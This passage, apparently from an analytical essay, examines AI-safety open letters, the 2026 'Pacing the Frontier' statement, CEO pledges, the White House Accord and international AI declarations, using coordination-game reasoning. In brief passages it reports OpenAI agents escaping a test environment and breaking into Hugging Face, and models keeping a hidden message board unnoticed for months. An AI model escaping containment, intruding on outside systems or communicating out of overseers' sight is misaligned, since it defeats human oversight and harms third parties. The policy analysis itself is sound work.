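The researchers deny misconduct. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the letter, he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

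Outsiders cannot settle this, because a company with good reasons to protect confidential material and keep the details of an investigation private would look much the same as one using a broad confidentiality rule to remove people it finds inconvenient. SB 53 might not have helped Korbak either, since a private evaluator is not on its list of recipients.

The three also feared that what OpenAI had said about their dismissals, inside and outside the company, had made former colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety. The statements could have had this effect even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who do not know exactly why the three were dismissed cannot tell what might get them dismissed too, so cautious ones will avoid anything that seems similar, including conversations that the rules allow.

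A dismissal that everyone hears about is a public signal, and it can silence people who are not afraid for themselves. With L = 4, Ana needed an 80 percent chance of success, and she had 83 percent when each of her nine colleagues was 65 percent likely to speak. If news of a dismissal lowers that 65 percent to 60, her chance of success falls to 73 percent and she stays quiet, although her own risk has not changed. An open letter warning that people are afraid could add to this effect, because each reader learns that the others may be too frightened to join her. The letter could also push the company to reassure its staff in public, which a private complaint would be less likely to do.

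No one has published a measurement of whether OpenAI's employees became quieter. One sign would be fewer of them signing their names to a safety statement than signed the July 2026 statement by employees of several AI companies. But a shorter list could mean that employees were afraid, that they disagreed with the new text, or that the most worried had already left.

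## The 2026 Pacing the Frontier statement and what followed

The *Pacing the Frontier* statement of July 2026 was much safer to sign than most of the staff letters before it. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it on the day it appeared, so their employees could sign without contradicting management. Over the next four months, the heads of the leading AI companies repeatedly discussed its subject in public, which makes it possible to compare what people signed with what their companies then did.

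### A request for tools

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a three-paragraph statement with signers all from companies that build advanced AI. They write that the leading companies believe they may soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Society may need a way to gain time, but competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to support international work on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" such development, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet.

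The race the signatories describe sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, so a signed statement cannot stop it on its own. Tools for checking how fast each company is developing AI might help, if governments also penalised companies that broke an agreement. Building support for these tools is closer to a coordination game, since an engineer or a senator has more reason to work on them if others will too.

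John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave almost this reason for signing. He wrote that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", and that he would like companies to start designing them before the government got involved. He called the need only "possible", and the list could make it common knowledge that many insiders thought a slowdown might be needed, but not that any of them would accept one at their own company.

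### Wording that people could agree on

In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits the wording for much of the statement's support. The drafters asked for preparation instead of action, wrote "pace" where earlier campaigns had written "pause", and did not spell out the worst dangers.

People with very different views could therefore sign. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies had to coordinate to slow down in order to survive. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent not to have a plan. Another OpenAI signer opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many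 signers, as saying "they don't want a pause". As with other broad letters, someone who saw only the names could not tell Gao's position from Ball's.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the organisation behind the pledge to march on Washington, went through the statement clause by clause and found it too soft. He thought its opening observation, that a better future is "not guaranteed", was a strange way to describe a technology that some experts expect to destroy civilisation. If engineers disagreed this way about a bridge, he wrote, the authorities would close it at once. He also doubted that security measures and oversight, two of the proposed uses for the extra time, could contain AI systems that were rapidly improving themselves. He would have asked for the option to stop before automated research got out of control. Even so, he was glad the statement existed.

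His sharpest point was that the phrase "address emerging risks" could mislead. He suspected that ordinary readers would think of models breaking out of test environments, while many signers meant that AI might replace humanity. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous and thinks the drafters were right to leave it so, because many people would not have signed a statement with a word like "stop" in it. But the ambiguity also limits what can become common knowledge. An engineer and a senator may each know that the other has read the statement and still have different ideas of what the signers fear.

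### How many employees signed

The statement had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to a GitHub user's copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). Of these, 267 (24 percent) were anonymous. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports 1,324 signatures by 2 August. About 86 percent of those signers had signed by the end of the first day, so the organisers had probably collected many names in private before publishing. If so, most signers did not have to sign publicly before others had.

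The AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed by that evening. Mowshowitz reproduces his figures.

| Company | Signatures | Staff according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The signature counts are close to akrolsmir's, but the staff numbers are unreliable because LinkedIn leaves out employees without a profile and includes people who have left without updating theirs. Google's figure is the least reliable because it seems to cover only DeepMind, while the signers include people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. The 199 Google signers are about 0.1 percent of its whole workforce of roughly 180,000. The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's shares is probably real, because OpenAI would need to have only about 3,600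 employees for the two to match.

### Signing what the employer endorses

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. An employee's signature from either company therefore does not show that she would defy her employer, whereas a signature against a Pentagon contract might.

Suppose that a fifth of Anthropic's staff would protest in public if the company broke an agreement to slow down. If management opposed the statement, perhaps 20 percent of these people and 1 percent of the others would sign it, and 83 percent of the signers would be people who would protest. If management's support raised the two rates to 25 and 6 percent, 9.8 percent of the staff would sign, which matches Trask's estimate, but only 51 percent of the signers would be people who would protest. The rates are invented, but management's support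 will lower this percentage whenever it increases signing by a larger factor among people who would not protest than among those who would.

The companies' support is informative because managers, not ordinary engineers, decide how fast to train new models. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed. An executive at a rival company could learn more from those names than from a thousand others, and a cautious employee could learn that it was safe to talk at work about a slower pace of AI development. Mowshowitz took the list as evidence that support was stronger than he had thought. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo also became more optimistic, largely because of the statement.

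Endorsing it required little of the companies, though, because the request was addressed to the government and concerned tools that did not yet exist. Around the same time, OpenAI signed a letter, led by Microsoft, defending AI models that anyone can download. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign that letter. Someone can consistently support both the statement and the letter, but a model is harder to pace once thousands of people have a copy.

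The companies also had a commercial reason to want clearer rules. Nolan writes that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting new models with little explanation. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

### Saturday, 12 September 2026

In the second week of September, one of the signers, Jacob Coxon, left the AI industry. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic who had previously worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Gulf News, *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree*). A few days later, the heads of the leading companies spoke up, one after another. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times of their statements, all in US Eastern time.

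At 10 a.m. Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. His second was an incident in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet.

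About an hour later, Elon Musk quoted the essay on X and wrote "Dario is right". This was a surprise. Mowshowitz had noted in July that Musk's AI company was the only conspicuous absence among the signers. Berkowitz writes that Musk had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, but Musk had signed the 2023 pause letter.

At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier". In an interview released that day, he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wrote that the essay pointed in the right direction but "the details need working through".

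By the evening, it was close to common knowledge among the leaders of these four companies that they all said they favoured a slower pace, which the pause letter had never achieved. Each statement made the next one easier, since Altman could agree knowing that two of his rivals already had.

Amodei and Altman seem to have taken their vocabulary from the July statement. Amodei linked to it and borrowed its title, and Altman repeated the phrase. In Schelling's terms, "pacing" had become a focal point, a word that rivals could all adopt without negotiating. But Berkowitz pointed out that they might still disagree about what "slow" meant.

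The leaders' views had been moving in this direction before the employees published anything. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. By mid-July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published calls for regulation, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The employees' statement may have made it easier for their leaders to speak in September, but the leaders' concern was already public.

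### Agreement and commitments

Amodei's commitment was the most specific of the day. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with almost the same access as employees, and said that Anthropic would allow this whatever its rivals did. He also called for two steps that depend on others. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He added that pacing did not mean halting training.

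Altman promised similar outside oversight the same day and said he would have more to share soon, Gulf News reports. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI did not have to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Musk and Hassabis made no promises in their short posts.

Late that night, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that this was an attempt to have the rules written in the companies' favour, or an election-season trick. He and others also argued that a slowdown would let China catch up.

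Sacks had a good theoretical reason to be suspicious. A company gains whenever its rivals slow down, so its call for a general slowdown, like the hunter's promise to hunt stag, reveals little about its own plans. The companies also had a political motive. Members of Congress were demanding action on AI less than two months before the midterm elections, and the companies may have preferred voluntary steps to a law such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence.

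Evaluators could make such promises more credible. Suppose a company gains 1 if all four slow down and loses 4 if it slows down and any of the others doesn't. By the same rule as for Ana, it has to be 80 percent sure that the other three will all keep their word. If it thinks each has an independent 90 percent chance of slowing down, the chance that all three will is only 73 percent, so it carries on. If evaluators raise its estimate for each of the others to 95 percent, the combined chance is 86 percent, and it slows down. This works only if the company would rather slow down with the others than race ahead while they wait.

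Amodei accepted part of Sacks's argument about China. He thought companies in democratic countries could slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese developers allowed. This limits any promise to slow down, because each company would have a reason to speed up again if the lead shrank.

### The White House Accord

ABC News listed pushback from President Trump, competition and the pursuit of profit among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now runs Musk's AI business. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

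The Accord's name is misleading because Trump's administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, not just machines far more capable than people. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence".

The Accord adopted Amodei's idea of outside scrutiny but not his call for a slower pace, so the companies could sign it without accepting any limit on how fast they worked. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

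In July, however, the employees had asked for international work on tools for pacing AI. The closest match by December was an agreement between the United States and China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help each government learn about an accident, but it would not measure or limit anyone's progress. One reader of Mowshowitz's post had predicted that the statement would fail because the administration did not want to give international bodies control over important technology. Another, who sometimes speaks to policymakers, thought that statements like this give them political cover to act. The administration did act, but mostly on controls inside companies.

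### What the companies had done by December

Some of the most visible changes at the companies followed security problems, not public statements.

| Change | Date | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused training and deactivated a research model | July | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model | August | Potentially critical cybersecurity risks |
| Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators | By November | Amodei's September commitment |
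| Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before using new models to improve later ones | 30 November | Amodei's proposed speed limit on self-improvement |

OpenAI took the first two steps before 12 September. Altman said the July break-in had forced the pause in training, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) attributes the slower release of Astra to what the company had learned about the model.

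The incidents also influenced the statements. Amodei named the Hugging Face break-in as one of his two reasons for writing. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people became far more alarmed in August, after learning that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board for months without the company noticing. The incidents could therefore have caused both the statements and the changes in conduct, even if the statements had no effect.

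Anthropic's steps are easier to connect to the campaign for pacing. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported that work with the evaluators had begun and proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on self-improvement and measures to pace the frontier. Anthropic also adopted a small version of the speed limit. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research to make future models more capable. The wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had also delayed training.

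In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) found the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 50 km/h instead of 90, and now thought 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50. He assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models are enough to reach dangerous capabilities, in which case the waits add up to 84 days. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait.

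Amodei hopes that rivals will copy such steps. When recruits turn down other companies to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says the companies almost always become more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but warns that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they do not care about, and other companies may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. He also thinks that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

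Progress does not seem to have slowed by November. In his essay that month, Amodei wrote that everything was happening faster and that AI was overtaking people in one field after another. This does not show that the September promises had failed, because Anthropic had only just announced the 14-day wait, and nobody knows how fast progress would have been without the statements.

Even a company that keeps to such a wait would slow down only a little. If help from AI had doubled its pace, so that it produced a new model every 13 weeks instead of every 26, the wait would lengthen the cycle to 15 weeks at most.

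## Signing and refusing to sign international AI declarations

Amodei argued that companies in democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over Chinese developers allows. If so, slowing down further would require an agreement between governments. So far, governments have mostly produced non-binding declarations, at four summits on AI in general and three on its military uses.

A government gives up little by signing such a text, but the signature can still help governments that watch each other. Suppose a defence ministry is willing to have lawyers review every new AI weapon, but only if its allies do the same, because the reviews would delay its purchases. The ministry can see from the list of signers which allies have accepted the principle, and each ally knows that the others have seen the same list. Officials who favour the reviews can also point to the list when colleagues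 object. However, a government that only wants others to hold back would sign too, which is Aumann's objection to promises that require no sacrifice.

A missing name is more informative at a summit than on an open letter. Most people who have not signed an open letter have never seen it, while every delegation at a summit has the text and knows that the others have it. Suppose that half of the potential signatories intend to follow a text, and that 90 percent of them would sign it if asked, compared with 60 percent of the rest. If a summit asks every government, the probability that a government with a missing name intends to follow the text is 20 percent. If only a tenth of the potential signatories ever see an open letter, the probability for someone whose name is missing is still 49 percent.

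### The AI summits

| Text | What signers agreed to | Signers | Major absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Recognise the risks of the most advanced AI and cooperate on them | 28 countries and the EU, 1 November 2023 | Neither the US nor China |
| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | 27 countries and the EU, 22 May 2024 | China |
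| Paris statement, 2025 | Make AI inclusive and sustainable | About 60, 11 February 2025 | US, UK |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Take note of voluntary projects on access, skills, science and energy | 88 on 21 February 2026, 91 by 24 February | Neither the US nor China |

The UK government (2023) announced the Bletchley Declaration as a shared understanding of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI. Its signers acknowledged that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The next day, a smaller group backed a separate statement on governments and companies working together on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and ten AI companies or divisions, but not China. The hosts chose who took part in that day's session, so China's absence does not show that it refused.

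The US and the UK gave different reasons for not signing the Paris summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the statement did not provide "enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal adequately with national security. The US seemed to fear that the summit was leading to too much regulation, while the UK thought the statement lacked substance, but the list of signers shows only that neither signed.

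A year later both signed in New Delhi. The declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses the word "risk". Its short passage on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Russia and Ukraine signed it, as did Israel and Iran. Unlike Russell and Joliot-Curie in 1955, these enemies signed a text that required almost nothing of them, so their agreement reveals much less.

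India's technology minister counted 88 signatories to the New Delhi declaration, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 91, according to ANI's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). About 118 countries took part in the summit, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026), so roughly a quarter had still not signed.

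### Whether more names meant weaker content

Over four summits, the number of signers tripled while warnings about catastrophe disappeared from the text. This suggests that governments weakened the content to gain wider participation, but the totals depend heavily on whom the hosts invited. The Bletchley Declaration, a statement by the countries attending, had the strongest warning and also the highest share of participants in support, since all of them backed it.

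Britain's behaviour does not fit a simple trade-off either, since it rejected the Paris text for containing too little. Yet it signed the New Delhi text, which has hardly anything on national security, so its stated objection to the Paris text was probably not its only reason for refusing.

The United States is a better example. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI in his speech at the summit. The declaration consisted of voluntary projects and promised to respect national sovereignty, so he had nothing to object to. The US also had a diplomatic reason to please its hosts, because India was joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains, during the summit. The US might have refused to sign a stronger text,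 but nobody tested this.

The declaration left out loss of control and national security risks, but Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people had discussed them "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever". Those conversations may have created common knowledge within small groups. But a minister who stayed at home, or a delegate who talked to different people, could not learn from the declaration that anyone was worried.

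### The companies' commitments

The most specific promises at any of these summits came from companies. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

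The deadline let outsiders check the first promise. By December 2025, ten months after the Paris summit, the evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed the commitments, but none of the Chinese signers was among the 12. The frameworks cannot all be credited to the commitments, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023 and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit.

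The second and third promises are harder to check because each company chose its own thresholds and could keep its word by setting them high. If a company never stops developing a model, outsiders cannot easily tell whether its models were safe enough or its threshold was too high.

In New Delhi, companies agreed to publish anonymised statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in under-represented languages, Nolan reports. Both promises are useful, but neither would require a company to hold back a dangerous model.

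### The summits on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The number of signers at these summits rose and then fell.

| Text | What signers agreed to | Signers | Major absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, 2023 | Develop and use military AI responsibly | More than 50, as of February 2026 | Neither the US nor China |
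| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, 2024 | Obey international law and keep human control over the use of nuclear weapons | More than 60, as of February 2026 | China |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, 2026 | Test systems, review their legality, keep records and set clear chains of command | 35 on 5 February 2026, 40 by 26 February, 45 on a later undated list | US, China |

The first two totals come from *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), an analysis by RSIS, a Singapore research institute. It says China endorsed the text at The Hague. A Reuters report describes both earlier summits as excluding China, but the RSIS analysis is probably more reliable on this point because it covers each summit separately.

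*US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) gives several possible reasons why relatively few of the 85 countries at A Coruña signed. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma" because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries did. If he is right, getting more countries to sign would not make restraint attractive.

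His description fits only some of the document's recommendations. REAIM (2026) recommends training operators and testing systems before use, which help an army whatever its rivals do. It also suggests arrangements for communicating in a crisis. These work only if the other side answers, so a government has more reason to set them up when others do. The dilemma arises over measures that would slow an army down or keep a weapon out of service. The wording on these measures is cautious. It calls for AI to support human judgement without replacing it, but lets the degree of human involvement depend on the circumstances.

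Yasmin Afina, a United Nations researcher who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding document. This resembles the choice between the general and the specific letter about a walkout. On nuclear weapons, however, the A Coruña text is less demanding than the Seoul blueprint. It omits the blueprint's call for "human control and involvement for all actions" concerning their use (Fortune 2024). RSIS finds the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on their arsenals, but the United States had accepted the clause in 2024. The change of US government between the two summits may explain the US refusal to sign better than any difference in wording.

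### Signing without the United States

Several people at A Coruña told Waldersee that tension between the US and its European allies, and uncertainty about their future relations, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. A government that depends on American protection may not want to be in a small group that the US regards as unfriendly. Signing is then itself a coordination game, because the more allies sign, the harder it is for the US to hold the signature against any one of them.

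The official list gives this explanation some support. The *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) lists 45 countries, including 22 of the EU's 27 members. The missing five are Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American forces to deter it. All five signed the New Delhi Declaration in the same month, as did the United States. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed at A Coruña. The five may also have wanted to avoid limits on new weapons, regardless of the US position.

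Britain also signed at A Coruña. Britain and the US had both refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, so the later signature is some evidence that Britain does not simply copy American decisions.

The list grew from 35 names to 45 after the summit. Early signers could have reassured hesitant governments, but the growth could also have come from delegations getting approval from their capitals or from Spanish diplomats continuing to ask for signatures. The three late additions in New Delhi came within days, which looks more like administrative delay than governments waiting to see who else had signed.

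The published list is alphabetical and undated, so it does not show whether late signers were reassured by earlier signatures or delayed by paperwork. If reassurance mattered, we would expect countries to sign soon after close allies or neighbours, and a prominent late signer to bring others with it, whereas delays from paperwork would not depend on who had already signed. Only ten countries were added, so at least 40 of the 50 attending countries that did not sign on the day had still not signed.

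Both superpowers' absence could be a stronger signal than any of the later additions, because a cautious government can see that the two countries with the most advanced military AI have not signed, and that every other government has noticed. RSIS argues that the summits can remain useful because middle powers started them. That is plausible for shared testing methods and training, but less so for limits that a country would accept only if the countries with the strongest armies did too.

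### An understanding announced on television

In November 2026, the US and China reportedly agreed on one such limit. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the agreement in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026): humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and nobody should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

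The first rule would bar a drone from choosing its own target, but the third would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

Other accounts of the talks were vaguer. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) quotes the only line on AI in China's official account, which calls for the technology to stay "always under human control" but does not mention armed forces. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Thorbecke called the limit Bessent described "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation.

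The US and Chinese governments have put earlier understandings in writing. In November 2024 the White House stated that Xi and President Joe Biden had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", as quoted in RBC-Ukraine's *Biden and Xi agree*. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes the year of negotiation that produced this statement as "grinding diplomacy". After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) listed a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents among the outcomes.

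Even written accounts can differ when each side publishes its own. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders also agreed in September to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua's list omits this and uses "AI" throughout. After an earlier summit in May, CFR noted that the White House's fact sheet mentioned rare earths but China's main account did not name them.

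Trump and Xi may have left Shenzhen with common knowledge of what they had said to each other, as scientists did at a Pugwash conference. But the officers who would have to follow the rule were not in the room. An American admiral who wants to rely on it needs to know his Chinese counterpart's orders, and that the counterpart would interpret "major" as he does. A joint text would not guarantee either, but both officers could read it, and each would know that the other could.

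An understanding without a published text lets leaders accept a limit in private that they would reject in front of domestic critics, and test whether it works before committing to it. Bessent gave up part of this privacy by announcing the agreement on television, and an interview is a poor substitute for a text that both sides have approved. Trump and Xi will have an early chance to publish such a text when they meet again in Miami, which is due to happen in mid-December.

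The United States and China seem more willing to accept limits from each other than from a large group. Nine months before Bessent's interview, neither had signed the A Coruña text, which is looser on human involvement than his first description. RSIS also notes that in 2025, a year after Xi and Biden agreed on human control of nuclear weapons, every nuclear-armed state voted against a UN resolution on AI and those weapons or abstained. The two countries may have objected to other parts of these texts. But a rule between two rivals also gives each something specific in return, while a country that signs a text with dozens of others restrains itself even if its main rival doesn't sign.

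### Whether signers later act

Most research on whether signing changes what governments do has looked at binding treaties. In 2000 the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted an International Monetary Fund rule against restricting certain foreign payments were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that these countries were already the most likely to follow the rule, so signing mostly revealed who would comply and did little to change their behavior. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signers with similar countries that had not signed and still found an effect. Such comparisons can account only for differences that researchers have measured, which do not include a government's private intentions.

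This selection problem is probably worse for non-binding declarations, because governments can choose texts that describe what they already do. Suppose 80 percent of the A Coruña signers review new AI weapons for legality, compared with 30 percent of other countries. If 75 percent of the signers already did so before the summit, signing probably explains only about 5 points of the 50-point gap.

Despite selection, other governments can still learn something about what a country will do from its signature. This holds even if signing changed nothing, as long as countries that do not intend to act are less likely to sign. Only the 5 points are relevant to whether summits make military AI safer.

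The A Coruña text would allow a better test than most, because several of its recommendations are easy to observe. It encourages governments to name an official responsible for military AI and to keep records of incidents. Researchers could find out which of the 85 attending countries already did these things in February 2026, then see whether signers adopt the practices they lacked faster than non-signers. They would still have to consider whether the signers were planning the changes anyway.

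It is also hard to tell whether the companies' commitments changed their behavior. Zhipu, which signed in Seoul, appeared to keep its word when it reviewed the security of its GLM 5.3 model before releasing it in stages in 2026. But Thorbecke reports new safety measures at several leading Chinese companies at about the same time, including DeepSeek and Tencent, which had not signed. She attributes the change to debates abroad and growing pressure in China, including the government's plans for AI legislation.
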